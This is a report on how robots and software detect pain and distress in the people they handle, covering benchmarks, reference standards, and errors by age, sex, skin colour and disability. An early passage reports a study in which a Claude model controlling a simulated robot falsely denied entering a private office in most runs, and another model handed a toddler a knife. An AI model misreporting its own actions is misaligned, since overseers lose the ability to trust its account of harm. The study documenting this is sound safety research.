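*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on the same day. It tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help could be valuable at a bedside, where a model that can't see the woman's face could call a nurse instead of guessing. On 10 November, Google DeepMind introduced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

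Some newer models still have trouble perceiving situations that they handle safely in writing. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always chose safely when they read about the situations, but they often misunderstood what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In another situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. A robot's own account of whether it hurt someone might be unreliable in the same way. The study used situations designed to bring out failures, so its figures do not estimate how often these failures would happen in a home.

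Developers do not yet claim that people can depend on these models for protection. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of its model, rules out safety-critical uses, including healthcare. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier model's ability to stop when people enter its work area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, reports that the lower-level controller must still keep contact forces within limits, whatever the language model outputs.

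### Contact that is part of the job

TouchSafeBench counts every contact between robot and person as a failure, and Google DeepMind's proximity test rewards stopping when someone is near. Neither test suits a robot that turns a woman in bed, because it has to touch her throughout. Even a perfect collision monitor would raise the alarm as soon as the robot began and provide no further information. The robot needs to detect whether the contact hurts her, and a high score on either test would not show that a model can do this.

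These benchmarks also contain no real people in pain. The people in the ASIMOV videos come from a video generator, those in TouchSafeBench are computer-generated figures, and the walkers in the real recordings were not in distress. Researchers have at least measured the error rates of purpose-built pain models on the faces of real patients, including some with dementia.

A general model could still have one advantage over systems that look only at the face, because it can also consider the circumstances. Given the care record, it might connect a held breath with an inflamed shoulder, or recognise that a grimace during a knee exercise is expected. The same information might also mislead it into reporting shoulder pain just because the record mentions a shoulder problem. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to test it on recordings of real transfers and know which transfers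 had caused pain.

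## Deciding what counts as a correct detection

A detector's error rate depends on the reference standard, the measure that testers take as true when they mark its answers. Suppose the robot turns the woman in bed and she stiffens, but her face barely moves. A coder watching the video gives her a PSPI score of 0, and a nurse at the bedside writes "no pain". When the nurse asks her a minute later, she says it hurt, about 6 out of 10. If the robot's detector reported nothing, it was correct by the coder's score or the nurse's note, but by the woman's own report it missed a harm.

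### Four standards and their faults

| Reference standard | What it records | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person's own rating, usually from 0 to 10 | Leaves out people who can't answer; people use the scale differently and may play down pain |
| Observer with a checklist | Signs such as groaning, grimacing and pushing carers away | Misses pain without signs; counts signs that have other causes |
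| Stimulus strength | The heat, current or pressure that the experimenter applied | The same stimulus hurts some people and not others |
| Facial coding, such as PSPI | A few facial movements | Misses pain behind a still face; counts similar movements that have other causes |

Self-report comes closest to the experience itself, and IASP notes that it is widely considered the primary source of information about pain when a person can give it. But ratings can be unstable. Prkachin and Hammal describe a study in which many of the people who rated the pain of intense cold as the "worst pain imaginable" later gave questionnaire answers that implied considerably less pain. In older experiments, people rated electric shocks as less painful after seeing someone else tolerate them well. A single rating for a whole transfer also doesn't show when it hurt.

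Experimenters who label pain by the stimulus they apply know exactly when the stimulus started and don't need anyone to judge faces. But these labels record what the equipment did, not whether the person felt pain. In the Mainz pressure study, the median pain threshold on the chewing muscle was 15 N, so labelling every 15 N press as painful would be wrong for about half the volunteers.

Developers like facial coding because it gives a score for every frame. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) reports that PSPI, a facial coding score, can be 0 when someone is in pain and does not include raised eyebrows or movements of the head and body. The paper recommends replacing PSPI as the standard with self-reports and observer scales for each segment of video.

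### How closely faces follow felt pain

PSPI, a facial pain score, correlates only modestly with self-reported pain, although *Pain in 3D* calls it the gold standard for judging pain from the face and describes the two as "strongly correlated". Bi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.36 to 0.37 from a 2008 study by Prkachin and Solomon, only slightly above Rezaei and colleagues' figures for shoulder patients. At that level, the facial score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in what patients report. *Self-reports of pain intensity and direct observations of pain behavior* (Labus, Keefe and Jensen, 2003) pooled 29 studies of observed pain behaviour in general and found an average effect size of 0.26, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25. The effect size was 0.35 for acute pain, and 0.40 when people rated their pain soon after the observation. These higher figures are more relevant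 to a robot pressing on a shoulder, but still modest.

The link between self-reported pain and facial expression is weak partly because some people's faces move much more than others'. In *On the relationship between self-report and facial expression of pain*, Kunz, Mylius and colleagues (2004) applied increasingly painful stimuli to 40 young volunteers. As pressure increased, volunteers whose pain ratings rose more steeply also showed a steeper rise in facial expression. But a volunteer's average rating did not predict how expressive their face was overall. A change in a person's own face is therefore better evidence of pain than a comparison with someone else's.

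Facial scores carry information about pain. *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses* compared people with and without intellectual and developmental disabilities. In both groups, facial scores correlated with self-reports and with stimulus strength, while none of the bodily signals, such as heart rate, correlated with stimulus strength.

*Personalized Automatic Estimation of Self-reported Pain Intensity from Facial Expressions* (2017) tries to correct for differences between people with an expressiveness score, the ratio of an observer's pain rating to the person's own. If a man reports severe pain while an observer sees almost none, his ratio is low, and the software can treat his small facial movements as signs of greater pain. But as Prkachin and Hammal point out, the score requires earlier ratings from the same person. It can't help with a new patient or one who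 can no longer rate pain.

Many painful events produce no visible expression. In *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating* (Hayashi, Ikemoto and colleagues, 2018), researchers pressed stiff filaments between the fingers of 12 students, and three adults rated the students' faces on video. The observers saw no pain in 78% of trials where students rated their pain below 30 out of 100, and in 46% of trials where students rated it 30 or above. The observers agreed almost perfectly, with scores of about 0.95 where 1 is complete agreement, even though they often missed pain that the students reported. Observers can therefore agree on wrong labels, although researchers often cite such agreement as evidence that their labels are sound.

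### Circular labels

Most accuracy figures for face-reading detectors use PSPI as the standard. When Rezaei and colleagues' system reached an AUROC of 0.86 for people with dementia, the "painful" frames were those that human coders had scored as painful from the same faces. The result shows that the software can reproduce much of the coders' scoring, but not how often the coders or the software are right about pain.

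An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Of 1,000 transfers, 200 hurt. The person's face shows pain in 110 of these (55%), close to the rate Hayashi and colleagues found for stronger pain. The face makes similar movements in 40 painless transfers because the person is talking or straining, so coders label 150 transfers as painful. A detector reproduces the coders' labels with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its disagreements with them are unrelated to whether the transfer hurt.

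| Marked against | Transfers that count as painful | Of these, detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders' PSPI labels | 150 | 135 | 90% | 95% |
| Actual pain | 200 | About 104 | 52% | 91% |

A better camera or a larger network could bring the first row close to 100%, but it would raise sensitivity to actual pain only to about 55%, because the coders found only 110 of the 200 painful transfers. The developers' published figures would steadily improve, and the developers would not know that the detector was missing nearly half of the painful transfers. The same problem arises when developers judge an app such as PainChek by its agreement with an observer checklist, the Abbey Pain Scale.

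### What observers miss and what they add

Prkachin and Hammal cite many studies in which observers underestimate the pain that people's behaviour shows. This is odd, because many people in pain show no sign of it, so a visible grimace probably means that the pain is significant. Prkachin and Hammal also warn against treating the absence of a grimace as evidence that someone is comfortable.

Care staff can also miss pain by choosing the wrong method. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, studied 156 residents of seven nursing homes in Maryland. Staff mostly asked residents about their pain over the past five days, and 13% of those asked reported some pain. Research evaluators then watched all the residents during activities such as washing or getting out of bed. They used PAINAD, a checklist that gives 0 to 2 points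 each for breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. By this measure, 27% had pain.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the assessments took place at different times, movement can provoke pain, and a single point on the checklist counted as pain. The study also recruited only residents whose records showed pain or treatment for it, so neither figure measures how common pain is in nursing homes. The predictors of pain under each method are more informative. Residents with better cognition were more likely to report pain, with the odds rising by 19% for each extra point on a 15-point test. The odds of observed pain on PAINAD were about five times as high for residents with musculoskeletal disease, such as osteoarthritis. This is what we would expect if questions mainly identified residents who could remember and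 describe their pain, while observation identified some whose joints hurt when they moved. Yet staff used the observation items for only 14 of the 66 residents with the worst cognition, for whom the guidelines recommend them.

The angle from which observers see a face also affects how they rate pain. In *Pain Expressions in Dementia* (Browne, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues, 2019), 61 students watched silent ten-second clips of 40 older people, each shown from the front and from the side. The students' pain ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with trained coders' facial scores in the side views, but only 0.40 in the front views. During the physiotherapy examination, the students also gave higher ratings from the side (4.6 out of 10) than from the front (4.1). Trained coders gave almost the same scores from both angles, so a camera beside the bed can supply usable recordings for labelling.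 However, the study measured accuracy as agreement with the coders. It did not compare the students' ratings with the pain ratings that the older people without dementia gave themselves during the sessions.

Observers also judge some groups differently. In *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding*, Stopyn, Hadjistavropoulos and Loucks (2020) showed 164 students videos of 30 patients. On a 100-point scale, the students rated the pain of people with dementia 11 points higher than that of younger adults and 9 points higher than that of older people without dementia, although nobody had told them who had dementia. The researchers treat this as bias because facial expression scores did not differ significantly between the groups. However, each group had only ten patients, and the average facial score was about 7.1 for those with dementia and 5.4 for the younger adults, so some of the gap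 in ratings may reflect stronger expressions or more pain.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, avoided this problem by using deepfakes to show the same expression on different people. They took 100 pictures of faces in pain and edited the apparent age, the skin tone or both, which gave four versions of each face. Online workers scored the action units. White versions received PSPI scores about 10% higher than Black versions from workers on a US platform and 11% higher from Chinese workers. Older versions scored 3% higher than younger ones with the first group and 5% higher with the second. So ratings can be biased even when raters score only muscle movements rather than pain.

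The cause is less clear. Workers scored brow lowering and nose wrinkling higher on the white versions, but cheek raising and upper-lip raising higher on the Black ones. A general belief that Black people feel less pain would not obviously explain this mixture. Changing the skin tone may also have changed how visible wrinkles and shadows were in the grey pictures, although software found no significant shift in the position of facial features. Whatever the cause, a detector trained on these labels would learn the difference. Averaging the scores for the Black and white versions before training reduced the gap in a model's predictions by about a quarter.

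Other evidence is mixed on how common such bias is. The four studies in *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* found that neither race nor gender reliably changed judgements of pain, but Prkachin and Hammal describe ample evidence that skin colour does. The raters in the deepfake study were not certified coders, and those in the age study were students, so these effects may differ in size among trained coders or experienced nurses.

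### Why fear and sadness are harder

The evidence that faces reveal emotions such as terror is weaker than the evidence that they reveal pain. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a scowl to reveal anger, angry people would usually have to scowl (high sensitivity) and other people would rarely do so (high specificity), across situations and cultures. The researchers concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance predicts, but that they also express anger in many other ways and scowl for reasons unrelated to anger.

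Defenders of the older view cite classic experiments in Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how people there posed the face they would make if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognised the emotions with high accuracy. But a posed face shows what people think grief looks like, which may differ from how grieving people look.

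Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied differently, arguing in the same journal issue as the review that six stereotyped expressions are too narrow a test of what faces can reveal. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* later supported this with people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial reaction to a video was a very good predictor of the average feeling it produced, but individuals varied a great deal. This is evidence against the claim that faces carry little information about feelings, but it doesn't help a robot much, because the robot has to judge one person on one occasion.

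Pain has some advantages here. Researchers can cause it safely, at a known moment, and ask people about it immediately. Newborns and adults make the same core facial movements when in pain, and other mammals make similar ones. Prkachin and Hammal also describe a program that sorted faces into pain, six emotions and a neutral expression with 84.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. But the emotional faces were posed, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

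Expressions of pain overlap with those of other states. In *The Delaware Pain Database*, faces that raters saw as more pained also tended to look more fearful (correlation 0.43) and somewhat sadder and more disgusted. Smrke and colleagues found that fearful expressions were associated with pain in people with dementia, whereas the evidence on grimacing was mixed. A robot that mistook disgust at a bad smell for pain or fear would stop unnecessarily.

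### Choosing a standard by purpose

PSPI is a suitable standard for software that replaces a facial coder, because the software only has to reproduce the coder's scores. For a pain chart in a nursing home, the best standard is the resident's own answer about pain at that moment. If the resident can't answer, the best standard is a checklist that staff complete while the resident is moving.

A detector that stops a robot needs each event labeled by whether the person would want the robot to stop. A pain score is a poor substitute, because people differ in how much pain they accept. The label also covers fear without requiring anyone to decide which emotion a face expresses. Commonly used shoulder-pain and heat-pain datasets don't include this label. The Mainz volunteers' button presses came closer, but they recorded pain, which a person can feel without wanting the robot to stop.

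Researchers could collect such labels as follows:

1. Begin with people who can answer. During real transfers, give them a button that stops the robot, and record when they press it.
2. Replay the video immediately afterwards and ask about moments when they did not press. Include moments picked at random, because asking only about visible winces would leave out the pain that nobody noticed.
3. Ask observers to label the same recordings, with sound and the whole body in view, without seeing the detector's output or the person's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how many unwanted events the observers miss.
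4. For people who can't answer, use several observers, including someone who knows the person well, and let them mark "cannot tell". The miss rate from step 3 is only a rough guide here, since people with dementia may show pain more strongly.
5. Report the detector's sensitivity and specificity separately for labels from the people themselves and labels from observers.

The second step is the important one for the woman in the bed. She stiffened, but her face stayed still and she may have been too polite to press the button, so the only way to record the event correctly is to show her that moment and ask what she felt.

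## Errors by age, sex and skin colour

A detector with good average error rates can still work badly for some groups of people. It can fail them at two points. The software may not find the person's face in the picture at all, or it may find the face and score a painful expression too low. For any group of people, then,

sensitivity = share of painful faces found × share of those recognised as painful

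To measure these errors by group, researchers need pictures of many different people. The shoulder videos show only 25 patients, and Rezaei and colleagues had no record of race for them or for the older people filmed in Regina.

### Finding the face

Taati and colleagues made the SynPAIN dataset to fill this gap. They used a commercial image generator, Ideogram 2.0, to create 5,355 imaginary people, each with one neutral picture and one expressive picture, for a total of 10,710 images. In the expressive pictures, 2,736 people show pain and the other 2,619 are doing something painless, such as talking or laughing. The people are aged either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93. About half are women, and the five ethnic groups are almost equal in size. The whole dataset, including 40 short videos, cost less than $800.

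The group ran version 9.1 of FaceReader on every image. The table shows how often it failed to find a face.

| | Pain | Other expressions | Neutral | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29.9% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 11.4% |
| South Asian | 17.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 7.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| White | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| East Asian | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| All | 12.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

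FaceReader also lost a larger share of old faces than young ones (6.8% vs 1.2%) and of men's faces than women's (6.6% vs 2.0%). It did worst on Black men, losing 18.8% of their images, compared with 0.1% for White women.

FaceReader's failures are concentrated on painful faces, which matter most to a harm detector. These faces make up about a quarter of the images and three quarters of the failures, so the average failure rate of 4.2% makes the program look more dependable than it is for people in pain. The average would look even better on a real ward, where most faces are calm. If 20 of 1,000 transfers were painful and FaceReader failed at the rates in the table for neutral and painful faces, it would fail to find about 12 of the 980 painless faces and 2 or 3 of the 20 painful ones. The supplier could truthfully say that the program finds 98.6% of faces, although it misses one in eight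 of the painful ones.

The gap between groups in finding faces also leads to a gap in detecting pain. If a second program recognised pain in 90% of the faces showing pain that FaceReader found, the two together would detect 87% of White people's pain but only 63% of Black people's.

Failing to find a face is also some evidence of pain. In the example of 1,000 transfers, the chance that a person is in pain rises from 2% before the robot looks to about 17% if FaceReader can't find the face. A robot that treated "no face" as "no pain" would carry on even though pain had become more likely.

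### Recognising the pain

Taati and colleagues also used SynPAIN to test PwCT, the detector that compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person. The table shows its AUROC for each group.

| | Young | Old | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.718 | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.778 | 0.697 |
| South Asian | 0.654 | 0.690 | 0.639 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.750 | 0.692 | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.721 |
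| White | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.682 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
| East Asian | 0.779 | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.788 | 0.708 |
| All | 0.729 | 0.663 | 0.670 | 0.749 | 0.696 |

PwCT did almost equally well on Black and White faces (0.697 and 0.690), but FaceReader lost Black faces far more often than White ones. The comparison is loose because the programs differ, but it suggests that a developer who tests only pain recognition could miss a large difference by skin colour. Age and sex affected both programs. PwCT was less accurate for old faces than for young ones in every ethnic group except South Asians, and the drop was largest for East Asians. The researchers attribute this to the small number of older East Asian people in PwCT's training videos.

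F1 scores can hide the age gap. PwCT's F1 was slightly higher for old faces (0.707) than for young ones (0.681), but 55% of the old people in SynPAIN are in pain, compared with 47% of the young. A higher proportion of people in pain tends to raise F1 but not AUROC, so AUROC is the fairer comparison here.

A shortage of old faces in the training data doesn't fully explain the gap between young and old faces. The group also trained a new network on SynPAIN itself, with both age groups well represented, and the AUROC was still lower for old faces (0.692) than for young ones (0.755). Training on old faces alone lowered the AUROC for old faces to 0.643. A network trained only on men scored 0.574 on men, not much better than guessing, while one trained only on women scored 0.750 on men. Real men's faces presumably do show pain, so the more likely explanation is that the image generator drew pain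 less consistently on men.

### Limits of generated faces

SynPAIN's images are generated, so nobody in them felt pain. An image is labelled painful if its prompt asked for pain, in words ranging from "in pain" to descriptions of single movements such as a lowered brow. Two people who sorted the images by expression agreed with the prompts 96% and 94% of the time. The average PSPI from FaceReader's measurements was 6.7 for painful faces, 4.3 for other expressions and 2.9 for neutral faces. The order is right, but the neutral average is above the score of 2 that Rezaei and colleagues count as pain. Either the neutral faces look tense or FaceReader detects movements that aren't there.

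The differences between groups may also come partly from the generator. If it gives a Black man a more extreme pain expression than a White woman, FaceReader may fail to detect his face because of the expression rather than his skin colour. The deepfake study of human raters avoided this problem by putting the same expression on faces with different skin tones, but SynPAIN doesn't match expressions. Generators may also associate certain emotions with certain ages and sexes, which *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) investigates.

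The generated women's faces also look more alike than the men's. Taati and colleagues scored pairs of faces for similarity, and two pictures of the same imaginary person typically scored 0.72. Between 2.0% and 5.7% of pairs of different women in the same ethnic group scored above 0.8, compared with 0.3% to 1.9% of pairs of men. A test on these women's faces therefore covers less variety than the number of women suggests.

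The pictures are also easier for a detector than those from a bedside camera, because nearly all the faces point straight ahead and the prompts excluded glasses, hats and hands. SynPAIN is useful for finding groups that a developer should check with real people, but its percentages don't estimate how often a detector would fail in a care home.

### Older people with and without dementia

After finding a face, many programs locate its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tested seven landmark programs on 688 front views of 86 people from the Regina collection. Every program received the same box around the face, so failures to find the face did not affect the results. An image counted as a success if the average landmark error was within 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven programs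 did worse on people with dementia, succeeding on 51% to 72% of their images, compared with 72% to 92% for people without it. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than at the brows or jaw. This matters for pain detection because most of the movements in PSPI are around the eyes and nose.

Dementia itself may not cause these errors, because the people with dementia in the Regina collection as a whole were also older on average and lived in care homes. The programs did worse on side views of both groups. The four that could handle side views succeeded on 35% to 45% of images of people without dementia and 22% to 37% of images of people with it. A camera at the side of the bed may help a human coder, but it could make this software perform worse.

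Later stages can partly compensate for such errors. On single frames, PwCT matched the human coders less closely for people with dementia than for people without it, but this difference did not appear over 20 seconds. Prkachin and Hammal report almost equal AUROC figures for the two groups.

FaceReader identified facial movements poorly on real faces, even when it detected the face. Lautenbacher and colleagues compared version 7 with manual coding on 400 five-second clips of 40 people whose legs they heated until it hurt. On average, FaceReader detected 36% of the action units (facial movements) that the coders had marked, and 43% of its own detections were correct. The comparison was lenient, since FaceReader only had to detect the right movement somewhere in the clip.

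The program did better on some of the movements that matter for pain. It detected 63% of lowered brows (AU4), and 67% of its reports of them were correct. It also detected 71% of eye closures (AU43), but only 19% of those reports were correct. It detected 15% of raised cheeks (AU6) and 36% of tightened eyelids (AU7). In earlier studies of posed expressions, mostly by young actors, the program had detected about 75% of movements, so tests on actors are a poor guide to its performance on people in pain.

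Lautenbacher and colleagues found that FaceReader's detections were less often correct for people aged 40 to 65 than for those aged 20 to 39, though the share of movements it detected didn't differ significantly. The older group averaged only 52 years old, and the researchers suspect that FaceReader would perform worse on very old faces. Rezaei and colleagues tried FaceReader on their own videos, which included many people over 80, and left its results out of their comparison because it performed so poorly.

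*Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, appears to contradict these findings, but it had no separate measure of pain to check the software against. It analysed 22,194 assessments of 3,144 Australians with dementia. Staff had used PainChek, an app that detects nine facial movements with a camera and records a carer's answers about 33 other signs. Neither age nor sex had a significant effect when the researchers related the facial movements to the app's pain scores. But those movements count towards the score, so if the software missed a man's raised cheeks, his pain score would also be lower and the analysis wouldn't reveal the error.

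### Men and women

The clearest measurements of sex differences on real faces come from the shoulder videos. In *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and two neural networks to separate frames with a PSPI of 0 from all others. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

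| | Painful frames missed, men | Painful frames missed, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 17.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 18.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Convolutional network | 14.5% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

All four programs had about twice as high a miss rate for men's pain as for women's, and raised more false alarms for women. This suggests that they more readily classify women's faces as showing pain. The training data may have contributed to this. About two thirds of the painful test frames show women, and the share in the training data was probably similar, because the researchers split each person's frames between training and testing in the same proportions. They then created extra painful frames for training to match the number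 of painless ones, which raised the number of women's training images from 14,606 to 27,384 but men's only from 14,413 to 20,630.

The error rates are probably too low, because frames of the same people appeared in training and testing. The archive also has only 12 men, so a few with faint expressions could account for much of the difference. The gap was small in the Regina videos, where PwCT's correlation with the coders was 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women, all with dementia. Taati and colleagues suggest that the earlier study had too few people to detect the larger gap they found in SynPAIN. SynPAIN's generator could also have produced some of that gap, and checking this would require real videos of more men.

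Green and colleagues scored the programs by several definitions of fairness, which can conflict. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity for both sexes. Equalised odds also requires the same false-alarm rate. Demographic parity requires the program to report pain equally often in both sexes, which would be a mistake here because 23% of the women's test frames showed pain but only 11% of the men's. For a robot that must avoid hurting people, equal opportunity is the most important of the three, because a difference in sensitivity means the robot misses pain more often in one group.

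### Skin colour in photographs of real people

Studies of real faces have tested other tasks more often than pain detection. *Gender Shades*, a well-known example, tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. According to *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025), error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Performance was worse for women in *Gender Shades* but worse for men in SynPAIN, so a result from one facial task doesn't show which group another program will do worse on.

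Cabanas and colleagues tested a program that sorts faces into eight categories, such as fear, anger and neutral. Its sensitivity differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups. But only 52 of the 2,864 test images showed dark skin, or six or seven per category, so a single image could change the sensitivity for one category by about 15 points for that group. The result is therefore better evidence of how little data there is on dark-skinned people than of the size of the gap.

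Lighting is one reason software might miss darker faces. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures of picture quality in an international standard for face images. Most showed no clear difference by skin tone, age or sex. The exceptions were average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light), which were lower for darker skin. A robot whose software discarded frames that failed a fixed brightness test would discard more frames of dark-skinned people, especially at night.

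### Babies and children

Face detectors trained on adults work badly in neonatal intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* (2026), a review, attributes this to poor lighting, unusual head positions, objects covering the face and the different proportions of a newborn's features. It cites a study in which a face detector made for newborns improved mean average precision, a measure of how well software locates objects, by 8.6%.

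Detectors trained on newborns can do well. The review describes a collection of 25,000 images of 120 infants, on which the best programs chose the correct pain category out of four about 95% of the time. The collection averages more than 200 images per baby, so the result would be too optimistic if images of the same baby appeared in both training and testing. The review also lists small datasets and limited testing at other hospitals as continuing problems. Larger samples are becoming available. Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026) studied 1,000 newborns in hospital for *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, with the aim of developing an app that scores pain directly.

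Babies can't rate their own pain, so these programs learn from scales that adults fill in. Many babies also cry when they are hungry or tired. In one collection in the review, crying is a separate category from mild and severe pain, so a program could learn the difference. Sound and movement can help when a tube covers part of the face. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of Postoperative Pain* lists a 2021 system that combined data on the faces, body movements and crying of 45 newborns.

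For older children, *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* reports high accuracy across studies of patients aged from 18 hours to 18 years. The patients were having invasive procedures or recovering from operations, so pain was already likely. A household robot would more often meet a toddler screaming because someone took away a toy, and accuracy in these studies doesn't show that the robot could tell such screaming from pain.

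### Remedies and their measured gains

Researchers have measured the effects of three remedies on older people in the Regina collection.

| Remedy and measure | Without dementia | With dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a landmark program on older faces (share of images successful) | 82% → 96% | 62% → 90% |
| Training on pairs of pictures of the same person (correlation with coders) | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.48 |
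| Adding generated old faces (AUROC) | 0.763 → 0.779 | 0.787 → 0.778 |
| Adding generated old faces (average precision) | 0.293 → 0.319 | 0.396 → 0.419 |

Retraining gave the largest gain. Asgarian and colleagues conclude that it can't reduce the gap between people with and without dementia, but for the program in the table the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 6. However, the program failed about twice as often on people with dementia as on people without it before retraining, and about two and a half times as often afterwards. Retraining made another program worse for both groups, perhaps because it needed more training images than were available.

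A personal neutral baseline helped both groups but helped people without dementia more, so the gap between them widened from 0.04 to 0.10. Rezaei and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave a different network a simpler baseline by subtracting each person's average face from every picture. That network's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for people without dementia but only from 0.31 to 0.33 for those with it. People with dementia may have gained less partly because a baseline corrects for deep wrinkles in a resting face but not for misplaced landmarks.

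To test age-matched synthetic data, Taati and colleagues added the 2,895 old people in SynPAIN to 225,834 real images and retrained PwCT. Overall, average precision rose from 0.345 to 0.369. This measure is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged across the possible thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.125, because 12.5% of the test frames showed pain. The gain was statistically significant, but the change in AUROC, from 0.775 to 0.778, was not. For people with dementia, AUROC fell slightly. The added faces therefore probably make alarms a little more trustworthy, which is a good return on $800, but there is no sign that they help the detector find much of the pain it used to miss. The test also couldn't show whether they reduce differences in errors between skin colours, because the Regina data don't include skin colour.

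Separate thresholds are another option. None of these studies measured what they would gain, but the AUROC figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that scores for painful and painless faces follow bell curves of equal width. A detector set to a sensitivity of *s* then has

false-positive rate = Φ(z(s) − √2 × z(AUROC))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is its inverse. With PwCT's results on SynPAIN, a threshold that catches 80% of women's pain gives false positives on 46% of painless women's faces. If men's painless faces have similar scores, the same threshold catches only 70% of men's pain. A lower threshold for men would bring them up to 80% as well, but the false-positive rate for men would rise from 46% to 59%. Separate thresholds can equalise missed harms, then, but men would pay for it with more false stops.

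The robot would also need a way to select the right threshold. Staff could enter a person's sex or age, but software that inferred them from the face would add errors. Setting a threshold for each person, from recordings of them at rest and during routine care, would avoid sorting people into groups.

Changing the pain threshold doesn't help when the software can't find the face. If it fails to detect 29.9% of Black people's faces showing pain, as FaceReader did in SynPAIN, its sensitivity for them can't exceed 70.1%. Developers would have to improve the face detection or the lighting, or add a signal that doesn't depend on the face, such as the resistance measured by the robot's arm when a patient stiffens.

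## Errors by disability and culture

Software can detect a person's face and still miss their pain when the pain doesn't produce the signs it looks for. Some people's faces hardly move. Others grimace when nothing hurts, react late, speak in a way that speech recognisers can't process, or feel no pain when they are injured.

### Faces that move less

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, as *The Story behind the Mask* explains. Priebe (2016), in *Nozizeption, Schmerzverarbeitung und mimische Schmerzexpression bei Patienten mit Morbus Parkinson*, studied whether this also affects expressions of pain. The study applied painful heat to 23 patients and 23 healthy people, filmed their faces and coded the movements by hand. The patients took part once when their medication had worn off and again about an hour after taking it.

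Without medication, the patients showed less pain in their faces than the healthy group did, even though they began to feel pain at a lower temperature. Medication largely restored the strength of their expressions but not the pattern. With or without it, they raised their cheeks and tightened their eyelids less often than healthy people, and their most common movement was opening the mouth. PSPI doesn't count an open mouth, so the example face that scored 8 earlier would score 5 without its raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, however wide the mouth opened.

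Other signs of pain may also be hard to detect in these patients. Their sweat response to pain was weaker and slower than in healthy people, with or without medication, and Parkinson's can also change the voice and gestures. Their movement symptoms were fairly mild, averaging 18 on a 108-point scale, so the problem may be worse in later stages. Priebe did not test any software, so the study doesn't show how often a detector would miss their pain. The results suggest scheduling robot-assisted patient transfers for when the medication is working.

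Facial palsy weakens or paralyses muscles, often on one side of the face. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) filmed 36 patients and 36 healthy people posing emotions. A set of standard expression classifiers averaged 97% accuracy for the healthy people and 58% for the patients. The two groups sat in front of different cameras, which could explain some of the gap. To isolate the effect of asymmetry, the researchers generated 200 artificial faces and reduced only the movement on one side. In all 17 classifiers they tested, the score for the intended expression fell as the face became less symmetrical, though in some the effect was small.

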